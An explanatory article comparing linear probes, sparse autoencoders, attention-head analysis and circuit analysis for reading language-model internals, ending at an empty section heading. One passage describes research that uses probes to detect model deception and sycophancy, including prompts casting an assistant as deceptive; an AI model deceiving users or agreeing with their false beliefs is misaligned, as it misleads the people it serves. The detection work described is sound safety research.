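# Sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes, attention-head analysis and circuit analysis

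## What can be read inside a language model

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. The developers of a language model choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. Interpretability is needed because nobody writes the resulting program, and it is hard to understand from the weights alone. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, researchers examine the numbers inside a running model and change them to find out which ones affect its output.

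Four families of methods are prominent in this work. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one chosen concept in a model's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds those numbers from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Attention-head analysis examines the components that carry information from one word to another. Circuit analysis looks for a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. Studies of attention multiplied after the arrival of the transformer, the architecture behind today's main language models. The circuits programme took shape around 2020, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters.

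### The parts of a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin after seeing a similar sentence in training. The output would be the same in both cases, so they can only be distinguished by examining the inside of the model.

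The example is good for comparing methods because its circuit is "particularly well-understood", as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *ADAG*, since teams at Anthropic and at the research lab Transluce traced very similar steps in different models.

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which it then keeps updating. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts its length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

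The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer consists of an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, which the literature calls an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Both parts take the residual stream as their input and add their output back to it:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Since layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the original token vector plus the contributions of all earlier layers. This lets researchers split the final result into one share per component. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that all layers use to exchange information and that does no processing itself.

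Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a vector called a query for the current token, and a vector called a key for that token and every earlier one. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It also computes a third vector, the value, for each of these tokens, takes the weighted average of the values, and adds a transformed version of that average to the current token's stream. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head copies from, and what it copies comes from the values. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts of the computation are completely separable, so an analyst can study one without the other.

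In the Dallas prompt, the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, "is". The city's name is one position earlier, so the model can answer only if some attention head carries information about Dallas, or something already derived from it, to the last position.

The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that expands it, typically to four times its length, and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number. It then multiplies by a second matrix that shrinks the result to the original length. Each number in the expanded middle stage is a neuron. MLP layers account for about two-thirds of all parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), and Barez and colleagues list retrieving factual knowledge among their usual roles. An example of such knowledge is that Dallas is in Texas.

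After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. If the model gets the answer right, "Austin" has the highest logit.

### Activations, directions and superposition

An activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer for one token. A 50-layer model that processes eight tokens produces 400 such lists in the residual stream alone, and none of the numbers has a label.

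Much of the research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept may correspond to a direction, a fixed vector in the space of possible activations. To measure how far an activation extends along a direction, researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products. In two dimensions, the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If a model had a direction for Texas, a high value along it would indicate that the activation at that token represented something related to Texas. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have used single directions successfully in probing and steering for many concepts, but they have also found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several dimensions.

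The individual neuron would be the simplest unit to study, and some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing. Others are polysemantic, meaning they are active on seemingly unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages with which browsers fetch web pages. A possible cause is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

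In a simple case of superposition, three concepts share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. An activation that contains only one concept, at strength 1, measures 1 along that concept's direction and −0.5 along the other two, so the concept is easy to identify. If two concepts are present at strength 1, each measures only 0.5 because they partly cancel each other. Concepts stored this way therefore stay easy to identify as long as few are present at once, and SAEs depend on this condition to separate them.

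Whether a single number can mean anything also depends on where in the model it sits. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron a distinct unit in the arithmetic. The residual stream has no such units. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing into it. With four neurons per dimension in every layer, a 25-layer model has a hundred neurons for each dimension of the stream. An analyst of the residual stream therefore has to look for directions rather than individual numbers.

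### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose a researcher finds a Texas direction in the activation at "is" that is strong whenever the prompt names a Texan city. The model may use this direction to produce "Austin", or the information may be left over from earlier processing and no later layer uses it. The researcher cannot tell which by observing more prompts, because the direction and the answer occur together in both cases. The researcher has to change the internal state while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the output changes. There are three standard ways to do this.

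Ablation removes a component's contribution. In the simplest version, the researcher sets the component's activation to zero. But the activation may never be zero in ordinary use, so this change may itself disrupt the rest of the model. Mean ablation reduces this problem by substituting the component's average activation over a dataset. If removing one head makes "Austin" much less probable, that head contributed to the answer.

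Patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", records an activation, and inserts it at the same layer and token during a run on the Dallas prompt. If the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento, the inserted activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching is more informative than deleting an activation, because many kinds of damage can spoil an answer but damage rarely makes the model name California's capital by accident. Lindsey and colleagues obtained "Sacramento" with a related technique, exchanging only the parts of the activations they had labelled as Texas and California.

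For ablation and patching alike, researchers commonly report a difference:

effect = score in the normal run − score in the altered run

The score is often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Here it could be the logit of "Austin" minus that of "Sacramento".

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream while the model runs. It needs no second prompt at run time and no change to the weights, so it can also be used to control a model. Steering can also test what a probe has found. If a direction really represents Texas and the model uses it, adding it during a prompt about Oakland should make the model more likely to answer Austin.

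All three can mislead. Models often hold the same information in several places, so ablating a component may change nothing even if the model normally uses it. A steering direction may shift several concepts at once and produce the expected behaviour in an unintended way. Barez and colleagues therefore accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of how the behaviour comes about.

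### Representation and computation

What a model represents at a given point is a separate question from how it computes its answer. Suppose a perfect detector finds Texas at the token "Dallas". This shows that the model has linked the city with its state, but not whether it uses Texas to reach Austin or takes a memorised shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues make the general point that identifying a model's building blocks is not enough without knowing how they interact.

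Linear probes and SAEs mainly address representation. Attention-head analysis and circuit analysis mainly address computation. Their results for the Dallas prompt would differ accordingly.

| Method | Main question | What it would return for the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Representation | A score for how strongly the activation at one token indicates a concept chosen in advance, such as Texas |
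| Sparse autoencoder | Representation | A list of the dictionary features active at one token, perhaps including some that a person would label "Texas" or "state capitals" |
| Attention-head analysis | Computation | The heads that copy information from "Dallas" to "is", and what each of them adds there |
| Circuit analysis | Computation | A diagram of the components that lead from "Dallas" and "capital", by way of Texas, to "Austin" |

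The division is not strict. A probe's direction becomes evidence about computation once a researcher steers with it or ablates it, and many recent circuits are built from dictionary features. Attention analysis does not always explain computation. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, observe that a map of attention weights shows where information may travel, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it. A strong weight from "is" to "Dallas" would fit both the two-step route and the shortcut.

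### How to judge the methods

Methods with such different outputs do not compete on a single scale, so a comparison needs several yardsticks:

- Cost at scale is the computing, labelled data and human time that a method demands as models grow.
- Readability is how much a person can learn from the result, and with how much effort.
- Reliability is the degree to which a finding survives new data, new training runs and interventions on the model.

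Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating work of this kind, four of which concern reliability: whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of a behaviour the explanation covers, whether the finding is stable across random seeds and rewordings, and whether the identified components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. The fifth, human interpretability, can conflict with the others, since a diagram with well-chosen labels may be wrong where a probe that returns only a number is right. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often demonstrate how understandable a result is and give less attention to whether it matches the model's actual mechanism, which favours persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

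Researchers can also test whether a method beats a simpler one at a practical task, such as detecting a harmful request or changing a model's tone. The survey lists missing baselines among the field's chronic problems. Researchers often introduce a new method without comparing it with plain alternatives such as behavioural tests, random activations or individual neurons, so readers cannot tell how much the method contributes.

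The practical test matters most for SAEs because of their standing in the literature. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as "a dominant approach" to separating a model's representations into interpretable parts. It adds that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples as probes do, often outperform sparse dictionary learning. Both statements can be true, since the most widely used method may not give the best results, and the best method that needs no labels may still do worse than supervised methods where labels exist. The claim that SAEs are dominant in 2026 therefore needs to be tested, with separate evidence about use and about performance.

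## Linear probes and sparse autoencoders: two ways to read an activation

With both linear probes and SAEs, a researcher runs a model on some text, records the activations at one layer, and looks for meaningful directions among them. To train a probe, the researcher must also label each example by whether the concept of interest is present. SAE training needs no such labels and looks for thousands or millions of directions at once.

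### Linear probes

Probes began with image models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer to predict what an image showed, and left the model unchanged. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error on new images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured. The error fell because later layers held the information in a form that a linear classifier could use more easily. They had no more information about the image than earlier layers, since each layer receives only what the layers before it pass on.

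Alain and Bengio also probed an untrained network on handwritten digits. Its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a successful probe does not prove that a model has learned the concept.

For a yes-or-no concept, a probe computes

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a direction with as many numbers as x, and b is a single number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns any number s into a value between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the probability that the concept is present. This value is 0.5 when s is 0, so the probe's prediction changes from no to yes when w · x rises above −b. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 4,096 numbers, so a probe has only 4,097 parameters.

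Researchers usually find w and b by logistic regression. Each training example is labelled by whether the concept is present, and its loss is −log p if it is and −log(1 − p) if it isn't. A probe that outputs 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 when it is right and 4.6 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes dominate the average. An optimisation algorithm adjusts w and b to lower this average. The problem is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Researchers generally add a penalty on large weights, because with thousands of numbers per activation and perhaps a hundred examples, many directions separate the training data by chance.

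A simpler variant skips the optimisation. It takes the average activation of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recommended this difference-of-means direction after studying how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements. They argued that logistic regression can miss a concept's real direction when another concept overlaps with it.

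Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and a statement's topic along (0.6, 0.8), and that the topic's value is either −1 or 1, regardless of truth. False statements then have the activations (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.8), and true ones have (0.4, −0.8) and (1.6, 0.8). The difference between the true and false means is (1, 0), which is the truth direction. But no threshold along this direction separates the two groups, because the false statements score −0.6 and 0.6 and the true ones 0.4 and 1.6. Logistic regression tilts towards (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the topic direction, and along which every false statement scores 0 and every true one 0.8.

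The tilted direction detects truth better but is worse for steering. Adding (0.8, −0.6) to an activation raises truth by 1.25 but also lowers the topic by 0.75, whereas adding (1, 0) changes only truth. For classification, Marks and Tegmark correct the difference of means by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how activations vary within each class. In the example, this produces the same tilt as logistic regression. In their experiments, logistic regression and difference-of-means probes were about equally accurate, but the difference-of-means directions influenced the models' outputs more.

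The trade-off does not always hold. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression and difference of means on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression detected better and difference of means steered better for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations. The pattern was reversed for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this reversal partly to the data.

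### Labelled examples and pooling

A probe learns from its labels, so carelessly chosen labels can train it to detect the wrong thing. Researchers therefore often use contrastive pairs, in which one example shows the behaviour and a closely matched one does not. To study deception, Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true facts and made two versions of each, one preceded by an instruction describing the assistant as honest and the other by an instruction describing it as deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and trained the probe only on the tokens that remained. These tokens were identical in both versions, so the probe could not rely on vocabulary to distinguish them.

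As a different safeguard, 29% of the negative examples in their sycophancy data showed the assistant honestly agreeing with a user who was right. A probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify these as sycophantic.

Probes can work with little data. Bajwa and Poesio used up to about 1,500 examples of each class, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. Positive examples of rare behaviours are hard to find, but a few may be enough, according to *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026).

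Both teams judge a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. AUROC needs no threshold, which helps when comparing probes whose scores have different scales.

A label usually applies to a whole text, while the model produces one activation per token. Researchers have to combine, or pool, the activations or their scores into one result. Suppose a probe's scores w · x on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 0. The common choices then give very different answers:

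- Last-token pooling uses only the final token and returns 0. The final token is a reasonable choice because attention has given it access to everything before it, so its activation may summarise the text.
- Mean pooling returns 1. Averaging the activations before scoring them gives the same result, since the score is linear.
- Max pooling returns 4. It catches a concept that appears in a single word, but one stray high score is enough for a false alarm.
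- Softmax pooling takes a weighted average in which higher scores get exponentially more weight. Here it returns about 3.8.

Attention pooling learns the weights instead. The probe has a second vector, q, that determines how much each token counts, while w still determines the score:

score = Σ αⱼ (w · xⱼ), where αⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ)

With this change, the overall score is no longer a linear function of the activations, but researchers still group such classifiers with linear probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares attention pooling with the simpler rules. It also adds a compromise between the mean and the maximum, which averages scores over a sliding window and takes the highest average. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) depart further from the original design. They first pass each activation through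 a small neural network, and they use several sets of attention weights.

No single pooling rule works best in every case. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), last-token pooling worked best for detecting environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content. The choice of layer also matters. Researchers commonly train a probe at several layers and keep the one that does best on held-out examples.

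### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs are based on sparse dictionary learning, which researchers developed in the 1990s and used widely on images. In this method, an algorithm learns a large set of patterns so that any given example can be rebuilt from a few of them. If language models store concepts in superposition, this kind of algorithm might recover the directions that represent those concepts.

Two teams showed within weeks of each other that a simple neural network could do this for language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small models, the larger of which had 410 million parameters. In October, Bricken and colleagues published a detailed study of a one-layer model, in which they decomposed the activations of its 512 neurons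 into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. By mid-2024, Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*.

Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's architecture resembles that of an MLP layer, so the two should be similarly able to extract features.

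An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of the activation, x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the activation has 1,000 numbers and the dictionary has 16,000 features, W_enc has 16,000 rows of 1,000 numbers. Each row is a direction that detects one feature, much like the w of a probe. W_dec has 16,000 columns, and each column is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. b_dec represents a typical activation, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Each entry of b_enc raises or lowers the threshold at which one feature becomes active.

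Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term in the SAE's training loss is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total strength of all m features. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild the activation from thousands of features at once without separating anything. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

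Training proceeds as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and a large body of text. For GPT-4, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, picked a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They expected it to hold many features without being specialised in predicting the next token.
2. The language model processes the text, and the researcher stores its activations. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages and kept the activations of 250 tokens from each, which made 10 billion vectors.
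3. The researcher shuffles the vectors, so that each batch mixes material from many passages.
4. The SAE encodes and decodes one batch, in their case 8,192 vectors. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts W_enc, W_dec and the two biases to reduce the loss.
5. The algorithm keeps every column of W_dec at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could evade the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and the directions correspondingly long.
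6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the loss stops improving or the budget runs out. Bricken and colleagues made a million updates and used no vector twice.

Cunningham and colleagues gave each feature a single direction, shared by the encoder and decoder, because they reasoned that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Bricken and colleagues let the two directions differ and found that when features had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions tilted away from each other, which reduced confusion between the features. In this respect the encoder resembles a logistic-regression probe, which tilts away from an overlapping concept for the same reason, and the decoder resembles a difference of means.

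### Three concepts in two dimensions

Superposition limits both methods, and the earlier case of three concepts that share two dimensions shows where. In coordinates, their unit directions, 120 degrees apart, are:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The SAE has one feature per concept. Its biases are zero and its encoder directions equal its decoder directions, so z₁ is d₁ · x, or zero if that product is negative. The probe for concept one uses w = d₁ and b = −0.25, so it classifies the concept as present whenever w · x is above 0.25. Every active concept has strength 1.

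| Active concepts | Activation x | w · x | Probe: is concept one present? | SAE strengths (z₁, z₂, z₃) | SAE squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | No | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | No | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Three | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | No | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| One and two | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| One and three | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.25 |
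| Two and three | (−1, 0) | −1 | No | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | No (wrong) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is active, ReLU removes the negative values for the other two, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. When two are active, the SAE identifies the right pair but assigns each a value of 0.5, so its reconstruction points in the right direction but is half the correct length. The probe is correct in all these cases because it only has to place the score on the right side of 0.25.

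Three active concepts cancel out, leaving an activation identical to one with no active concepts. No method that reads only this activation could recover them. The SAE's squared error is zero here, so its training objective doesn't show that anything is missing.

In this example, checking whether z₁ exceeds 0.25 gives the same answers as the probe, but the two methods find the direction differently. Logistic regression needs activations labelled for concept one, and it doesn't learn to detect the other two concepts. SAE training has to find all three directions from unlabelled activations, using a loss that makes no reference to concepts.

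### TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty makes an SAE systematically underestimate the strength of features, even when it has found the right ones. This is called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature is active with true strength a, and the SAE has learned its correct direction, with length 1. If the SAE gives the feature strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best value is 0.9. Shrinkage occurs because the penalty applies to how strong the features are, although its purpose is to limit how many are active.

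Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK version keeps the k largest values that the encoder computes for a token and sets the rest to zero, and its main loss is only the squared error. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. In their tests, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. A drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, whether it is a comma or a technical term. A later variant, BatchTopK, sets the limit for a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.

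JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ. Values below θ become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) combined JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, which depends on the number of active features but not on their strengths.

Suppose that the encoder computes values for four features on two tokens, A and B, before it applies any of these functions:

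| Version | Token A: 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 | Token B: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 |
| ReLU with biases lowered by 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 |

Plain ReLU keeps the weak values of 0.1, which may be only interference from other features. Lowering the biases removes them but also reduces all the other values. TopK and JumpReLU remove them without shrinking the values they keep, and JumpReLU also keeps the third strong feature on token B.

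The sudden jump makes the threshold, θ, hard to train. A tiny change in θ usually switches no feature on or off, so the loss stays the same and can't be used to tell which way to adjust θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by estimating the effect from values in a narrow window around the threshold, where a small shift could switch a feature on or off. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity. They were also more accurate than Gated SAEs, an earlier design that uses one calculation to decide which features are active and another to measure their strength.

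However, better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not guarantee better features. In the example with three concepts, a TopK SAE with six features and k = 1 could assign three features to the single concepts and three to the pairs, since the activation for "one and two" is itself a unit vector, pointing away from d₃. This SAE would reconstruct every activation in the table perfectly with at most one active feature. But concept one would be split between its own feature and the features for the two pairs that include it. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 that reconstructs everything and reveals no structure.

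### Why features die

Many sparse autoencoder features stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of a dictionary can die without countermeasures. They cite a sparse autoencoder from Anthropic in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. Dead features waste computation and leave fewer directions for the remaining concepts.

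A feature can get stuck at zero because of how ReLU affects training. When the encoder computes a negative value for a feature, ReLU sets the feature's strength to zero, and a small change to its encoder weights leaves it at zero. That token therefore gives the optimiser no signal to change those weights. If the value is negative on every token, the feature is stuck. The same happens in a TopK SAE to a feature whose value is never among the k largest.

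Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why features die far more often in some models than in others. With the same settings, almost no features died on GPT-2, while over 70% died on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. In some models, certain dimensions have values that are large on average and vary little between tokens. Suppose the average activation is (10, 0) and tokens differ from it by about 1. A new feature with the encoder direction (−1, 0) starts with values around −10, so it is inactive on every token. It could recover if b_dec moved close to (10, 0), since the encoder subtracts b_dec first, but this takes a very long time when the average is large. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the size of the average relative to the variation between tokens predicted the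 initial death rate, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for two definitions of death.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by resampling. At four points in training, they reset each feature that had been inactive for 12,500 steps to point towards an activation that the SAE reconstructed badly, which gave the feature something useful to represent. Gao and colleagues instead added a second loss that trains dead features to predict the error left by the live ones. They also initialized each feature with matching encoder and decoder directions. In their largest SAE, with 16 million features, only 7% were dead.

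*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training constraint that prevents features from going dead. It reports almost no dead features on two small models, compared with about 20% for standard ReLU SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data and finds that BatchTopK SAEs still lose features when very few may be active per token, even with the extra loss. These features activate occasionally, but so rarely that they count as dead.

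### A chosen concept or a whole dictionary

To train a probe, the researcher first chooses a concept and then uses labeled examples to find a direction for it. The labels define what the probe's score is supposed to mean, so the researcher doesn't have to interpret the probe afterwards. On the Dallas prompt, a probe for Texas would give no information about state capitals, and detecting those would require another set of labeled examples and another probe.

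Training an SAE produces a dictionary of numbered, unlabeled directions. Researchers must then work out what each feature responds to, usually by collecting the texts on which it is most active. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write the descriptions, which include "legal terms and court case references" for one feature and words beginning with "w" for another. Such labels vary in quality, and they describe when a feature is active without proving what the model uses it for.

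A researcher looking for a particular concept must then search the dictionary, for example by reading the labels. Gao and colleagues also searched with a hand-written prompt, ranking features by how much each appeared to favour one set of next words over another, and quickly found features related to profanity. They also used labelled data from 61 classification tasks. For each task, they trained a one-feature probe on every feature and kept the best.

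Kantamneni and colleagues combined the two methods more fully. They ran labelled examples through an SAE and selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the positive and negative examples. They then trained a logistic regression on those features alone. The result is still a probe and still needs labels, but each weight belongs to a feature that may have a readable description.

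An SAE can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do. But an SAE can only show what its dictionary contains. If training produced no feature for Texas, or split the concept among features for individual cities, a search for "Texas" may fail even though the information is in the activation. A researcher with labelled examples could still train a probe to detect that information.

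## Attention heads and circuits: two ways to trace a computation

A probe or an SAE may detect a representation of Texas at the token "Dallas", but neither shows how this information reaches the final token, "is", or leads to the answer "Austin". Attention-head analysis can trace how the information moves between tokens, and circuit analysis is an attempt to explain the whole computation from the prompt to the answer.

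### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which produce its queries, keys, values and output. Elhage and colleagues showed that these matrices work in two pairs. W_Q and W_K determine the score between the current token i, whose activation is xᵢ, and any token j up to that point:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

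The softmax function turns these scores into the attention weights. Most models first divide the scores by a constant, which the formula leaves out:

αᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

W_V and W_O determine what the head adds to the residual stream at token i:

output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

Researchers call the first part the QK (query-key) circuit and the second the OV (output-value) circuit. Because the two are separate, an analyst can run the model once, record all the attention weights α, and treat them as constants. A head's output is then a linear function of the activations, which makes its effects much easier to trace.

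The separation between the QK and OV circuits also limits what a single head can do. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit lets the head attend to "keep" from either "in" or "at", but the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep".

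In such a small model, a researcher can read these effects from the weights by calculating how much a head's attention to each token raises the logit of every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this produces a table of 2.5 billion numbers for each head. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked for a summary statistic that would show whether a head mainly raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. By their measure, 10 of the model's 12 heads were mostly copying.

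### Induction heads

Two heads in different layers can do something that neither could do alone. Given a text of the form A B … A, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. An example is the prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", if a model splits it into the tokens "Vernon", "Durs", "ley", "and", "Petunia" and "Durs". The mechanism has three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The activation at "ley" now also contains the information that "Durs" came before it.
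2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final "Durs". Its keys depend on the information that the previous-token head added, so the key at "ley" matches the query. If the score is 6 at "ley" and 0 at the other five tokens, "ley" receives a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 5), or about 0.99.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "ley" to the final position and raises its logit.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head changes the keys of a later head. Heads can also change the queries or values of later heads. One-layer models have no induction heads, since no earlier head can add information about the previous token to the keys.

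*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and it must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot meet both criteria by relying on common word pairs from the training data.

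The team then asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Across 34 transformers, induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads formed, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, however, they had mainly correlational evidence that induction heads account for most of it.

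Later experiments provided causal evidence from somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect, so losing that many heads doesn't by itself explain the drop.

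Induction heads also have a fairly simple structure. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that changes along only three dimensions of the parameter space accounted for the heads' formation in a simplified transformer. The training time before a head emerged grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple it.

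### Reading heads in a large model

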